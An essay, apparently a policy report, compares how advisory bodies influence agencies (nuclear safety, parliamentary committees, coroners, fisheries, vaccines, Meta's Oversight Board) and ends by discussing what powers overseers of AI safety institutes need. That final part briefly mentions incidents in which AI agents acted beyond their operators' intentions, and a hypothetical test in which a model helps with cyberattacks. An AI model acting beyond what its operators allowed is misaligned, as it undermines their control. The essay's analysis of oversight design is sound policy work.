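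The department had similarly tried to restrict access in 2018. Congress eventually directed the two agencies to write an agreement on how they would work together, and the Board says the department is now breaking it. The Board asked for an explanation by May 30, 2026 and did not get one. As of late November, the Board still lacked full access to information about the Nevada site where the department conducts underground plutonium experiments, according to *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026).

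The Board's loss of access and its loss of members make each other worse. Congress can still put pressure on the department, but it depends on the Board to know what to ask for. Savannah River Site Watch's *DOE's Illegal Attacks Against DNFSB Safety Oversight Board* (2026) quotes a Seattle Times report that this is happening while the department speeds up weapons manufacturing and relaxes some of its own safety standards.

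### Parliamentary committees

In Britain, select committees of the House of Commons examine the work of government departments and recommend changes. By convention, the government replies to each report within two months. Their members are politicians rather than technical experts, so the committees are an imperfect comparison with the Board, but they make far more recommendations.

In *Assessing the Impact of Parliamentary Oversight Committees* (2013), Meghan Benton and Meg Russell studied the work of seven such committees from 1997 to 2010. They classified the committees' recommendations by the size of the change requested, compared them with the government's replies, and tried to find out whether the government had carried them out. They also interviewed people who had worked on or with the committees.

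The government accepted about 40% of the recommendations, at least in part, and carried out a similar share, though not all the same ones. Ministers accepted some that they never put into practice, and rejected others that the government adopted later, occasionally after several years. Counting acceptances in the written replies would therefore give nearly the right total for recommendations carried out, but would misidentify some of them.

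Recommendations for small changes succeeded more often than those for significant changes, but about a third of the latter still succeeded. As with the FDA's agreement rate, this doesn't show how many of the changes the committees caused.

Benton and Russell thought that counting recommendations also missed much of the committees' influence. Their interviewees described officials who considered how they would defend a policy to a committee before adopting it. Influence on the FDA is hard to measure for the same reason, because officials anticipate criticism. This kind of influence depends more on the prospect of awkward questions in public than on a written reply two months after a report.

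### Coroners' reports

Coroners in England and Wales investigate violent, unnatural or unexplained deaths. A coroner who believes that somebody should act to prevent similar deaths must send a report to a person or organisation with the power to do so, such as a hospital or a government department. The recipient has 56 days to reply, and must either describe what it has done or will do, with a timetable, or explain why it proposes to do nothing.

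This duty is demanding on paper, since a recipient can't comply just by thanking the coroner, but there is no penalty for failing to reply. *Preventable Deaths Involving Medicines* (Harrison France, Jeffrey Aronson and colleagues, 2023) examined 704 of these reports from 2013 to 2022, all about deaths in which medicines played a part. Recipients should have sent 1,245 replies, but the researchers could not find 630 of them (51%) on the website where the judiciary publishes them.

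Some recipients may have sent replies that never reached the website, so the true non-response rate is probably lower. This hardly matters to outsiders, who can't use a reply they can't see. In 2025 the Chief Coroner began publishing a list of recipients who had failed to reply. The list makes a failure to reply more likely to be noticed, but there is little evidence so far of how well it works.

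Far less is known about what recipients did after replying. A coroner's role in a case generally ends with the report, and no national body routinely checks whether a hospital that promised new training provided it. Coroners also raise concerns rather than prescribe remedies. This is sensible, since a lawyer who has heard the evidence about one death may not know the best way to run a hospital. But it makes it harder to judge whether a reply deals with the problem.

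| | Nuclear safety board | Select committees | Coroners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to reply | 45 days | Two months | 56 days |
| Source of the duty | Statute | Convention | Statute |
| Who follows up | The Board's own staff | The committee, if it chooses | Usually nobody |
| Record | About 98% accepted | About 40% accepted, a similar share carried out | About half of replies published (deaths involving medicines) |

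The percentages in this table measure different things, so we can't use them to rank the three systems. But ministers answer select committees fairly reliably without any legal duty to do so, while many organisations that are legally required to answer coroners have no published reply. A committee can summon the minister again and ask why there has been no answer, which a coroner usually has no later occasion to do.

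### Does a duty to reply produce timid advice?

Critics could object that a duty to reply encourages the agency to write a polite letter that commits it to very little, and the advisers to recommend only what the agency will agree to.

The first half of this objection is largely right. Granholm accepted three requests to change a safety rule without agreeing to change it. The department had a legal reason for that, but the letter still counts as full acceptance even though it did not make clear whether the rule would change.

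The evidence that advice becomes timid is weaker. The Board's draft procedure gives the department a chance to persuade the Board to withdraw an unwelcome recommendation before the public sees it. The Board also dropped its request to keep annual approvals after losing that argument. But in 2019 and 2020 it made two recommendations that the department plainly did not want. The second criticised a rule the department was still writing, and the revised recommendation still asked for changes to that rule.

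The government accepts small changes more often than large ones, so select committees have an incentive to recommend small changes if they care about their acceptance rate. Yet they continued to recommend large ones, with some success. A committee that gets three of the ten major changes it asks for may well achieve more than one that gets eight of ten minor changes, even though its acceptance rate is 30% rather than 80%. Judging an advisory body by its acceptance rate gives it a reason to avoid recommending major changes, whether or not the agency has to reply.

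A duty to reply can also make advice bolder, because advisers who receive reasons can answer them. The Board could reaffirm its advice in 2021 partly because Brouillette had explained, part by part, what he objected to. If he had ignored the recommendation, the Board would have had to guess which of its 11 parts were worth pursuing.

### What makes a reply matter?

A deadline for replying is useful mostly because it gives outsiders a date on which to complain. It does little by itself, as the Board discovered in 2026. A deadline for finishing the work matters more, but under the nuclear law the department can meet that deadline by writing another report. Congress could discourage delay by requiring the Secretary to renew an overdue plan in person at a hearing, or by withholding part of the budget for new production until the department finishes the safety work. The second measure would be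 severe, and Congress would have to reserve it for serious hazards.

The agency should reply to each part of a recommendation separately and say what it will do, by when, and how others can check that it was done. An agency that accepts only the aim of a recommendation, or promises only to study it, should not be able to call that acceptance. It should also have to give reasons when it refuses. The Energy Secretary's reasons go to Congress and the public, who have less power to reject a bad explanation than the judges who review the EPA's reasons.

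The advisers, not the agency, should decide when a recommendation is complete. At Pantex, the Board kept the case open for a year after NNSA said the work was done, until it had heard whether the changes were effective. Checking this way takes staff, and coroners have none for the purpose. It also takes access, because an adviser who can't enter the building or read the reports has to rely on the agency's own account.

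The duty also has to apply when seats are vacant. If Congress will not let members stay until their successors arrive, it could allow the remaining members to issue formal recommendations, even if only one is left. A recommendation from one person would carry less weight than one from five, and a lone member with eccentric views could waste a lot of the department's time. But the Secretary could still reject any recommendation, and would have to explain why within 45 days.

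## What changes when the advice is binding?

Binding advice stops an agency from openly overriding its advisers, but it usually covers only a narrow question, and agencies that dislike the advice look for ways to avoid following it. In US federal waters, regional councils may not set catch limits above the level their scientists recommend. European ministers can exceed the scientific advice, and about seven in ten of the limits they set from 2001 to 2015 did so. Overfishing has fallen in both places, so the binding rule probably explains only part of the US decline.

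### How a catch limit is set

Fishery managers divide fish into stocks, which are populations they manage as a unit. NOAA Fisheries' *Status of Stocks 2024*, an annual report to Congress from the US fisheries agency, defines a stock's maximum sustainable yield as the largest long-term average catch possible under prevailing conditions. Overfishing means catching fish at a higher rate than the one that produces this yield. An overfished stock is one whose population has become too small, which can result from overfishing but also from disease, pollution or a changing climate.

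In the United States, eight regional councils propose the fishing rules for federal waters, and NOAA Fisheries approves them on behalf of the Secretary of Commerce. NOAA Fisheries' *Setting an Annual Catch Limit* explains the procedure. Scientists estimate the catch above which overfishing would occur. The council's scientific committee then lowers that figure to allow for uncertainty, and the council chooses an annual limit no higher than the reduced figure. Suppose the overfishing limit is 1,000 tonnes and the committee takes off 15%. The council may choose any limit up to 850 tonnes, so it can be more cautious than its scientists but not less. In practice, councils often choose the maximum.

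Congress added this ceiling in 2006. In the European Union, the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), an intergovernmental scientific body, advises on most Atlantic stocks. The European Commission proposes catch limits, and fisheries ministers from the member states settle them in closed meetings, usually in December. ICES cannot stop the ministers from setting limits above its advice.

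### How far did ministers exceed the advice?

Carpenter and colleagues found in *Landing the blame* that the ministers' limits for 2001 to 2015 were on average 20% higher than the scientific advice. Denmark and the United Kingdom, then a member, gained the most extra fish by weight, while Spain and Portugal gained the most relative to their quotas. Carpenter and colleagues also complain that outsiders cannot find out what happens in the negotiations, and so cannot tell which ministers asked for the increases and which merely accepted them.

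A limit above the advised level may still reflect the advice, as with the EPA's 2008 ozone standard. Suppose ministers would have left a limit at 100 tonnes, the scientists recommend 60, and the ministers settle on 72. Their limit is 20% above the advised level, but the advice has still produced 28 of the 40 tonnes of cuts the scientists wanted.

Comparing the limits with the advice is also difficult because the areas for which ministers set limits rarely match the areas for which ICES assesses stocks. The UK government's *Assessing the sustainability of fishing catch limits for 2026* warns that this mismatch leaves room for interpretation. How the advice is divided among the limits can determine whether a limit counts as a small override or as compliance, but it probably could not explain an average excess of 20%.

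Ministers continued to exceed the advice after 2015. LSE's *Progress on overfishing is at risk* (2016) put Ireland's quotas for 2016 26% above the advice and Spain's 24% above. In December 2025, ministers set a provisional mackerel quota in line with the ICES advice, according to the European Commission's *Fisheries ministers agree fishing opportunities* (2025). But they also reached a compromise that the Commission refused to support because it thought the permitted amount of fishing broke the EU's plan for the western Mediterranean.

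### What happened to overfishing

The US record has improved since Congress made the scientists' advice binding:

| US stocks | End of 2007 | End of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| With known overfishing status | 244 | 372 |
| Subject to overfishing | 41 | 23 |
| Share subject to overfishing | 17% | 6% |

The fall from 17% to 6% somewhat exaggerates the improvement, because scientists have since worked out the status of many more stocks, and the added ones may never have been in much trouble. If all 23 stocks on the 2024 list had been among the original 244, their share would be 9%, still only about half the earlier figure.

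Catches mostly stay within the limits too. NOAA Fisheries reports that catches did not exceed the annual limit for about 91% of stocks in 2024. Recovery has been slower, and catch limits can't restore damaged habitat or cool the water. *Drifting Off Course* (2026), from the campaign group Ocean Conservancy, counts 52 rebuilt stocks and 42 that remain overfished. It also cites a government analysis in which 65% of the stocks in rebuilding plans had flat or falling populations.

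In Europe, overfishing fell without a binding ceiling. The Commission's scientific advisers estimate that about three quarters of assessed stocks in the north-east Atlantic were subject to overfishing in the mid-2000s, and fewer than half by 2020. According to a 2026 Commission overview published by the Council of the EU, average fishing pressure continued to fall in 2024 in the Baltic, the Celtic Sea and the Greater North Sea, where it had once been 49%, 48% and 73% above the target, respectively. The Mediterranean has done much worse.

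So the United States probably has less overfishing than Europe, but other laws changed around the same time. In 1996 Congress began requiring managers to end overfishing and rebuild depleted stocks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Ending Overfishing and Rebuilding Fish Stocks in U.S. Federal Waters*. The 2006 law that made the advice binding also required annual catch limits in federal fisheries, and those limits took effect by the end of 2011. Some of the improvement may have come from having a firm limit at all, regardless of who set it. The EU also reformed its own policy and promised to fish every stock sustainably by 2015 where possible and by 2020 at the latest.

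These causes are hard to separate, as the case of red snapper in the Gulf of Mexico shows. From 1996 to 2006, managers allowed an annual catch of 9.12 million pounds, more than many scientists thought the stock could bear. They cut it to 6.5 million in 2007 and 5 million in 2008. The new law may explain the cuts, but so may a federal court's March 2007 ruling that the stock's rebuilding plan was inadequate under the older law.

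The politics also differ. An American council manages its region's fish under one national government, while European ministers bargain on behalf of rival fleets and share many stocks with Norway and Britain. A better test would compare American stocks whose limits exceeded the scientists' advice before 2006 with those whose limits did not, to see whether overfishing fell faster in the first group. The other new duties applied to both groups, so a large difference would suggest that the binding ceiling caused it.

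### Red snapper in the Atlantic

In 2026 the Trump administration tested how firmly the American limits hold. Recreational anglers off the south-eastern coast had a combined limit of 22,797 red snapper a year, according to National Fisherman's *Red snapper fight heads to court over expanded South Atlantic seasons*. On May 1 NOAA Fisheries gave four states "exempted fishing permits", which allow fishing outside the normal rules to test new methods. The states wanted to try their own ways of collecting data, and the permits gave them much longer seasons.

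Ocean Conservancy pointed out that anglers in Florida alone had landed 24,885 red snapper in a recent two-day season, 9% more than the annual limit for all four states. It calculated that at that rate, a 39-day season could bring in 485,000 fish, 21 times the limit. That estimate is surely too high, because anglers crowd onto the water when a season lasts only two days. But even a tenth of that catch would have been more than double the limit.

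The Southeastern Fisheries Association, which represents commercial fishermen, sued on May 5. A federal judge suspended the permits on May 21, the day before Florida's season was due to open, as NOAA Fisheries' *Effective Immediately, No Recreational Red Snapper Fishing is Authorized* (2026) announced. The order stopped what anglers had expected to be their longest season in years, according to the Associated Press' *Fishermen prepared for the longest red snapper season in recent memory* (2026).

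NOAA Fisheries withdrew the permits in June, and three of the states applied for new ones in July. NOAA Fisheries' *South Atlantic Red Snapper State Data Collection and Management Exempted Fishing Permits* (2026) reports that the agency received more than 6,000 comments, most in favour. The agency granted the permits but changed the states' proposed harvests and seasons to reduce the risk of overfishing.

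This is good evidence that the legal limits change decisions. The agency wanted to allow more fishing, and most of the people who wrote to it agreed, but it still backed down. However, the limit worked only because commercial fishermen, who compete with anglers for the same fish, had a reason to go to court. If nobody has an interest in enforcing a binding rule, it may have no more effect than advice.

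Managers can also avoid the scientists' ceiling on catch by no longer managing a stock, since there is then no catch limit to set. According to Ocean Conservancy, West Coast managers are removing 35 stocks of bottom-dwelling fish from federal management and moving another 18 into a category with few or no safeguards. NOAA Fisheries and the councils say they lack the time and resources to manage so many stocks. That may be true, since the agency has lost nearly 550 of its roughly 3,000 employees since early 2025.

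### Vaccination in England

The Joint Committee on Vaccination and Immunisation advises the British governments on which vaccines to offer. Since April 2009 the health secretary has had to carry out some of its recommendations in England, so far as is reasonably practicable. The Health Protection (Vaccination) Regulations 2009 set these conditions:

- The recommendation concerns a new national vaccination programme or a change to an existing one.
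- The committee is answering a question that the health secretary referred to it.
- An assessment shows that the vaccination would be cost-effective.
- The recommendation does not concern vaccination for travel or for people's jobs.

If a recommendation meets all the required conditions, the health secretary can't refuse simply because the money is needed elsewhere. Patients gained a matching right in the NHS Constitution, which sets out what they can expect from the health service.

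The vaccine against meningitis B shows how the cost condition works. In 2013 the committee provisionally advised against it as poor value. In March 2014 it recommended the vaccine for babies, provided that the government could buy it at a cost-effective price. Ministers and the manufacturers then negotiated for a year, and vaccinations began in September 2015. A company that knew the government had to buy its vaccine could have charged almost anything if there had been no cost condition. The condition limits the price, but the company still has a reason to ask for the highest one that counts as cost-effective.

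The duty has no deadline. The committee recommended a chickenpox vaccine for all young children in November 2023, and the programme began in January 2026.

The advice also binds in only one direction. The health secretary must carry out a qualifying recommendation to vaccinate but may offer a vaccine that the committee has declined to recommend. In September 2021 the committee decided that the health benefits of COVID-19 vaccination for healthy children aged 12 to 15 were too small to justify offering it to all of them. Ministers then asked the four chief medical officers to consider wider effects, such as missed schooling. The officers recommended one dose, and the government accepted.

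The 2009 duty probably didn't change many decisions, since ministers had generally followed the committee before then. Scotland's government, which receives the same advice but isn't bound by the English regulations, has adopted nearly all the same programmes. England and Scotland both began vaccinating boys against human papillomavirus, which causes several cancers, in 2019. Scotland started vaccinating older people against respiratory syncytial virus in August 2024, a few weeks before England did.

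This comparison may understate the duty's effect. Once England has to introduce a vaccine, Scottish ministers would find it awkward to deny their own voters the same vaccine, and the British governments often buy vaccines together. The duty may also matter most in a budget crisis, when a health secretary would otherwise postpone an expensive programme.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has an Oversight Board whose decisions are binding on some questions and advisory on others. The board began work in 2020 and consists of lawyers, journalists, former politicians and other outsiders, whom Meta pays through a trust. When the board rules on whether a particular post should stay up, Meta must comply within seven days unless doing so could break the law. If the board recommends a policy change, Meta only has to reply publicly within 60 days.

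By the end of 2025, Meta's Oversight Board had issued more than 200 rulings on individual posts, and Meta appears to have carried out essentially all of them. The board had also made more than 300 policy recommendations, and it reported that Meta had implemented or was making progress on about three quarters of them.

Both bodies have an interest in these figures. Meta reports what it has done, and the board, which wants to show that it is effective, grades the reports. The board does separate changes that Meta has demonstrated with published information from those that Meta merely says it has made. But the headline figure includes work in progress, which can remain unfinished for years.

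The gap of about 25 percentage points between the two compliance rates also doesn't measure the effect of binding power, because the requests require very different amounts of work. Restoring a post takes a few minutes, while changing a policy may require new software and training for thousands of moderators. Meta would probably comply more often with rulings on single posts even if they were only advice.

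A case from Cambodia gives a cleaner comparison. In January 2023 Hun Sen, then the prime minister, threatened his political opponents with violence in a speech streamed on Facebook. In June the board issued a binding ruling that Meta must remove the video and an advisory recommendation that it suspend his accounts for six months. Meta removed the video but declined to suspend the accounts, although suspending an account is hardly more difficult than deleting a video.

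Even so, the policy advice may have had more effect than the binding rulings. Meta removes millions of posts a day, so 200 rulings in five years cover a tiny fraction of its decisions, while one policy change can affect a whole category of posts. Meta has promised to apply rulings to identical posts in similar contexts where feasible, but this does not extend the rulings very far.

Meta has kept control of the most important policy decisions. In January 2025 it ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech without first asking the board for a policy opinion. Three months later the board complained that Meta had acted hastily. The board's power over individual posts did not let it stop the change, and it used Meta's new rules as the starting point for later cases.

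### Kennedy v. Braidwood

The US Constitution limits how much power Congress can give to outside experts. Its Appointments Clause requires the President to nominate, and the Senate to confirm, the government's principal officers. Congress may let the head of a department appoint inferior officers, who work under supervision. People who only give advice are not officers, so the clause does not apply to them.

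In *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* (2025), the Supreme Court applied this clause to the US Preventive Services Task Force, a panel of 16 volunteer experts. Under the Affordable Care Act of 2010, most private insurers must cover, at no charge to the patient, any service the panel grades A or B. Braidwood, a Christian-owned business in Texas, objected to paying for drugs that prevent HIV infection. It argued that the panel's members exercised so much power that the Senate should have confirmed them.

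The Court disagreed by six votes to three. Justice Kavanaugh's majority opinion held that the members are inferior officers because the health secretary supervises them. The secretary can dismiss them at will and can review and block their recommendations before insurers have to comply, since the law gives insurers at least a year's notice.

But the same law says the panel and its recommendations must be independent and, as far as practicable, free from political pressure. The majority read this as allowing members to use their own judgment while leaving the secretary free to reject their recommendations. Justice Thomas dissented, arguing that Congress had meant the panel to be independent and had never given the secretary the power to appoint its members.

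The Supreme Court ruled that the panel could keep its power over insurers because the secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., could dismiss the experts and block their advice. Patients therefore kept their free screening and medicines. Less than two weeks after the ruling, Kennedy postponed the panel's next meeting.

Courts have treated fishery councils similarly. The councils proposed catch limits and could also block the Secretary of Commerce from certain actions, such as repealing a fishery plan. Fishermen who disliked the limits argued that this authority made the council members officers, who had not been properly appointed. In March, the Fifth Circuit (2026) left a catch limit for greater amberjack in place. According to Bloomberg Law's *Fishery Council Stripped of Veto Power, But Catch Limit Remains* (2026), the court removed the council's veto, which made its members advisers.

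In September the Eleventh Circuit (2026) decided a challenge to a rule on gag grouper, another Gulf fish. It agreed that the vetoes were unconstitutional but kept the rule, because the council had only proposed it and the Secretary had then independently adopted it. SeafoodSource's *US appeals court upholds Gulf gag grouper regulations* quotes the court as writing that the vetoes "had no effect on the gag grouper rule".

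Taken together, these cases leave Congress with roughly the following choices:

| What the experts can do | Who must appoint them |
|---|---|
| Give advice with no legal force | Anyone Congress or the agency chooses |
| Make decisions that a department head can block | The department head, if Congress allows it |
| Make final decisions that no superior can block | The President, with the Senate's consent |

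Even if the Senate confirmed the members of the last group, the President could probably dismiss them too under the Federal Trade Commission ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Congress therefore can't easily give experts both independence from the government and the power to bind it.

The scientists' ceiling on catch limits may avoid this problem because it binds the councils, whose proposals still need the Secretary's approval. The lawsuits over the councils' vetoes did not settle whether the ceiling itself is constitutional. Britain has no comparable constitutional limit, since Parliament can give binding power to anyone it likes. But the vaccination duty is in regulations, which ministers can amend more easily than an Act.

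### What binding power costs

Binding advice makes it harder to know whom to blame. In 2016 more than 800,000 people signed a petition asking the British government to offer the meningitis B vaccine to all children up to the age of 11. Ministers refused, citing the vaccination committee's advice. The refusal may well have been right, but parents who disagreed could not vote the committee out, and ministers could say they were following the experts. The committee was applying a cost-effectiveness test that it had not chosen.

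This objection is weaker when politicians have already settled the main value judgment. Congress decided that managers must prevent overfishing, so the scientific committees mostly have to work out how many fish can be caught within that limit. They still make some judgments about risk when they allow for uncertainty. Binding advice on an air quality standard would be harder to defend, because the experts would have to decide how much illness is acceptable.

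Governments and companies also protect themselves by keeping binding power narrow. The committee's advice binds England's health secretary only on questions the secretary has referred to it, and Meta's board can give orders only about posts. Congress gave the nuclear weapons safety board no binding power at all, for fear of stopping production. An advisory body that demands binding power may therefore have to give up some of the subjects it could have advised on.

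Giving experts more power also gives others more reason to control who they are, as the health secretary showed by replacing the federal vaccine committee. In fisheries, each council appoints its own scientific committee, which sets the ceiling on the catch the council can allow. Ocean Conservancy cites a survey in which more than 90% of council members said they represented a particular part of the fishing industry. Because a council can't exceed its scientists' ceiling, it has a good reason to look for scientists who will set a higher one.

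Binding power may make advice more cautious. A committee whose "yes" commits the government to a large expense has reason to wait for better evidence or attach conditions, as the vaccination committee did with meningitis B. But a committee that takes cost seriously might have done the same without binding power. In fisheries, binding power could lead scientists to recommend a lower catch limit if they fear a collapse, or a higher one if they fear bankrupting a port. I know of no study that measures how often binding power changes the advice in these ways.

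Following the advice also doesn't guarantee a good result. ClientEarth's *Key recommendations on setting fishing opportunities*, a briefing from environmental campaigners, argues that European fishing limits should be well below the scientific advice for single stocks, because both the advice and the requests that decision-makers send to the scientists are flawed. If the campaigners are right, a law that forced ministers to follow the advice could make limits that are too high look safe.

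### When should advice bind?

Making advice binding changes only the decisions on which the agency and its advisers disagree. It is a good idea if the advisers are usually right in those cases. Suppose they disagree on 20 decisions in 100, and the advisers are right on 14 of the 20. Binding advice would correct 14 mistakes and cause 6. If the 6 were much more harmful than the 14, the agency should keep the power to decide.

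Binding advice is most useful when each decision-maker has a reason to do something that hurts the group. Suppose five countries share a fish stock, and each minister can win an extra quota worth 10 to the national fleet. Each extra quota reduces future catches by 15, spread equally over the five countries. A minister who asks for more gains 10 and loses 3, whatever the others do. But if all five ask, each country gains 10 and loses 15. All five would be better off under a binding ceiling, even though each is tempted to exceed it.

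A duty to explain would do less to solve this problem, because the ministers may understand the science and have no new reasons to give. Publishing the advice might even help a minister show voters at home how much extra fish he or she won. The scientific advice to European ministers was public throughout the period Carpenter and colleagues studied, and the ministers exceeded it anyway.

The argument for binding advice is weaker for decisions that depend on several values or need to change quickly. An agency facing a sudden outbreak can't wait for a committee to finish a cost-effectiveness study. It also matters whether mistakes are reversible. If scientists set a catch limit too low, fishermen lose income for a year or two, and the uncaught fish are mostly still there. If ministers set it too high, the stock may take decades to recover. So it is more reasonable to let scientists set a maximum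 catch than the exact figure.

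## What powers would overseers of AI institutes need?

Overseers of an AI institute would need to see its drafts and its correspondence with developers, and to publish their own conclusions without its permission. The institute should also have to answer them within weeks. The overseers need binding power over only a few matters, mainly conflicts of interest. Advice alone would probably be enough on technical questions where the institute wants help, but not when it has something to gain by ignoring the advice.

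AI institutes are too new for anyone to have measured how much their advisers influence them, so this argument has to rely on evidence about other agencies.

### Which decisions could an overseer change?

An AI institute chooses what to test, what to publish and what to tell ministers. It also negotiates terms of access with developers, such as how many days its testers get and whether the developer may comment on the report, and it has to manage staff who used to work for the developers or are about to join them.

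The institute must also keep its own experiments under control. In several incidents in the summer of 2026, AI agents did things their operators had not intended. Britain's AI minister, Narayan (2026), says in *Artificial intelligence update* that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) itself reported at least one of these.

Only some of these decisions leave a public record:

| Decision | What outsiders can usually see | What they usually cannot see |
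|---|---|---|
| Which models and risks to test | Published test reports | Models and risks the institute left out |
| Terms of access | That the institute has an agreement | What the developer may limit or veto |
| What to publish | The final report | Earlier drafts and the developer's comments |
| Staff with ties to developers | Senior appointments and some declared interests | Who stepped aside from which test |
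| What to tell ministers | Advice that ministers release | Everything else |
| How to contain risky tests | Incidents the institute reports | Near misses |

An overseer who relied on the public record would learn least about the tests an institute didn't run. Suppose an institute publishes reports on 15 models in a year but skips a sixteenth, the most worrying of them, because the developer offered its testers only three days. Even if all 15 reports were excellent, readers couldn't tell from them that the institute had skipped a model.

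Advice to ministers is normally secret too, but in November 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, who read parts of the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day and published it that afternoon. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) gives the transcript. AISI warned that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them" and, according to *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026), that current safety methods have "significant limitations".

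Burnham was about to make AI the main subject of Britain's G20 presidency, so the letter helped his case. He chose to release it, and nobody could have forced him to if it had been inconvenient.

### Who can advise or review the institutes now?

According to AISI, its advisory board included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio in June 2026. The board seems to have no right to publish its advice or receive a reply, so it is purely advisory.

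Parliament has more leverage. In October 2026 the House of Commons business committee questioned AISI in public, after hearing from four AI companies and from former employees who had left OpenAI and Anthropic over safety concerns (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). Ministers must reply to each committee report within two months (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, 2026), but AISI does not have to give the committee its own reply.

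CAISI seems to have no outside committee of its own, only those of its parent agency. The National AI Advisory Committee has made recommendations on federal policy, and MeriTalk reported that the senators behind a 2026 bill on CAISI said they meant it to fit those recommendations. GAO can also audit CAISI. If GAO makes recommendations, the Department of Commerce, which houses CAISI, has 180 days to tell Congress what it is doing about them.

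The EU has the most formal arrangement. Its AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act, has a scientific panel of 60 experts. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454*, a majority of the panel can send the office a "qualified alert" about a risky model without being asked. The panel's secretariat must publish its opinions, except where this would disclose trade secrets, other confidential business information or the "strategic interests of the Union".

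An alert from the scientific panel lets the Commission demand information from a developer, test the model and request safety measures, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The European Commission's *Recital 163* describes alerts as triggering follow-ups such as investigations, but the Commission can decide not to use these powers.

The panel was also appointed late. In July 2025 the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts for a year, until the Commission's own investigative powers began in August 2026 (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*). But the Commission did not appoint the members until June 2026, so nobody could send an alert for ten of those twelve months. The panel has since become more active. On October 9 it held a special meeting about incidents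 in which developers lost control of their models, according to the European Commission.

### How the institutes differ from the FDA and the EPA

The FDA must eventually approve or reject each drug application, and the EPA must set a number for each pollutant. Anyone can compare those decisions with the advice. AISI and CAISI do not license models, so they make few formal decisions that an observer could count, and an agreement rate for their advisers would mean very little. (The EU AI Office is closer to an ordinary regulator.)

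The lack of licensing also makes a duty to explain much weaker, because at the EPA lawsuits enforce that duty. If AISI publishes a test report that is too favorable to a model, it is hard to say who could sue or what a judge would order.

The institutes' dependence on developers may matter even more. A drug company that withholds data does not get its drug approved, but *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model. According to the paper, the White House asked leading developers in September 2026 to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. AISI got its access back after 17 days. An institute in this position has a standing reason to keep developers happy, and an overseer's main job is to counter that pressure.

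The need for secrecy sets AI institutes apart from other technical agencies less than it seems to. A detailed account of how testers defeated a model's safeguards could help an attacker, so an institute has good reason to withhold some of its findings. But the FDA constantly handles trade secrets and still holds public meetings, and the surveillance oversight board published useful conclusions about classified programmes.

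AI institutes also have to work faster than the EPA. AISI found that the length of the cyber tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, according to Narayan. At that rate, it would double 12 times in the five years between the EPA's scheduled reviews of an air quality standard, a roughly 4,000-fold increase. An institute's advisers can't wait five years between reviews, and a developer could release a model before even a two-month deadline for a reply had passed.

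Many of the people who understand advanced AI have worked for the companies that make it. AISI's chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Some experts also work with more than one oversight body. Bengio, for example, sits on the EU's panel and has advised AISI. But the difficulty of finding independent experts can be exaggerated. The EU found 60 for its panel while excluding anyone whose current job or contract with a developer could affect their independence.

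The lessons about avoidance apply almost unchanged to AI institutes. An institute can leave its advisers out of a difficult case or replace them, as the FDA and the EPA have done. Precise advice should also be harder to evade, whether it concerns ozone or AI. But those agencies' advisers get outside help from courts, and from companies or campaigners with a reason to go to court. Overseers of an AI institute would lack that help and would have to find a substitute.

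### A softened report

The four designs are easier to compare on a single hypothetical case. An institute tests a model before release. Its testers try 40 times to get the model's help with a cyberattack and succeed 12 times. The draft report includes these figures and the conclusion that the safeguards are inadequate.

The developer objects that half of the attempts used special access that no customer will have, and that those attempts produced eight of the 12 successes. It adds that it has not yet decided how early to share its next model.

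The developer's first point is fair. A good correction would report a success rate of 20% with ordinary access and 40% with special access. Instead, the institute deletes all the figures and writes that its testers found "some weaknesses" and that the developer is addressing them. The official who approves this wording is privately discussing a job with the developer.

So the overseer must stop the institute from softening a report as a concession, without preventing it from making corrections. Suppose softening the report is worth 10 to the institute, because it protects access to the next model, and the institute would lose 30 in credibility if found out. As before, it will soften the report unless the chance of being found out is above one third.

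### Advice alone

Private advisers can see almost anything, because they cannot use it to embarrass anyone. Developers are less likely to object to such advisers, who can also give an opinion in an afternoon. Many of the institute's staff joined to find dangerous flaws in models, so they would presumably welcome a warning that their tests had missed one. Advice alone may well be the best arrangement for questions such as how to design a test.

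An adviser who saw the draft report might suggest giving the two success rates separately. This would address the developer's legitimate complaint, and an institute that had been careless would probably agree. But an institute that wanted to please the developer could thank the adviser and publish the vague version anyway. If there is a 5% chance that anyone outside finds out, the expected penalty is 1.5, far below the gain of 10.

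The institute can avoid advice without rejecting it, by sending the draft to its advisers after publication or describing the change as a minor edit. Busy institutes can also keep outsiders waiting without any bad intent. The chair of the business committee complained to AISI's director that the committee's July 2026 request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). A committee of MPs can complain in public, as this one did, but a private adviser would have to keep waiting or resign.

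### Publication with redactions

A right to publish would let overseers tell Parliament, journalists and other developers that something had gone wrong. In the example, they could write: "The final report omits the success rates given in the draft, and we have seen no security reason for the change." An attacker would learn nothing from this about how to defeat the safeguards. The same is true of much of what overseers need to publish, because it concerns how the institute behaved rather than how the model works.

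If publication raises the chance of being found out to 60%, the expected penalty becomes 18, and the institute is better off keeping the figures. It could still make the fair correction, because overseers who had read the developer's letter would know why the two rates should be separate.

Somebody has to decide what to redact, and if the institute or the developer decides, it can remove embarrassing sentences along with dangerous ones. In the example, control over redactions might bring the chance of discovery back down to 20% and the expected penalty to 6, and the institute would soften the report after all. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence an evaluator published about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Some of those redactions may have been justified, but readers could not tell which.

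The EU's rules have a similar weakness. Their exception for the "strategic interests of the Union" is broad, and the AI Office helps run the secretariat that publishes the panel's opinions. The office could therefore have a say in whether the public sees criticism of it.

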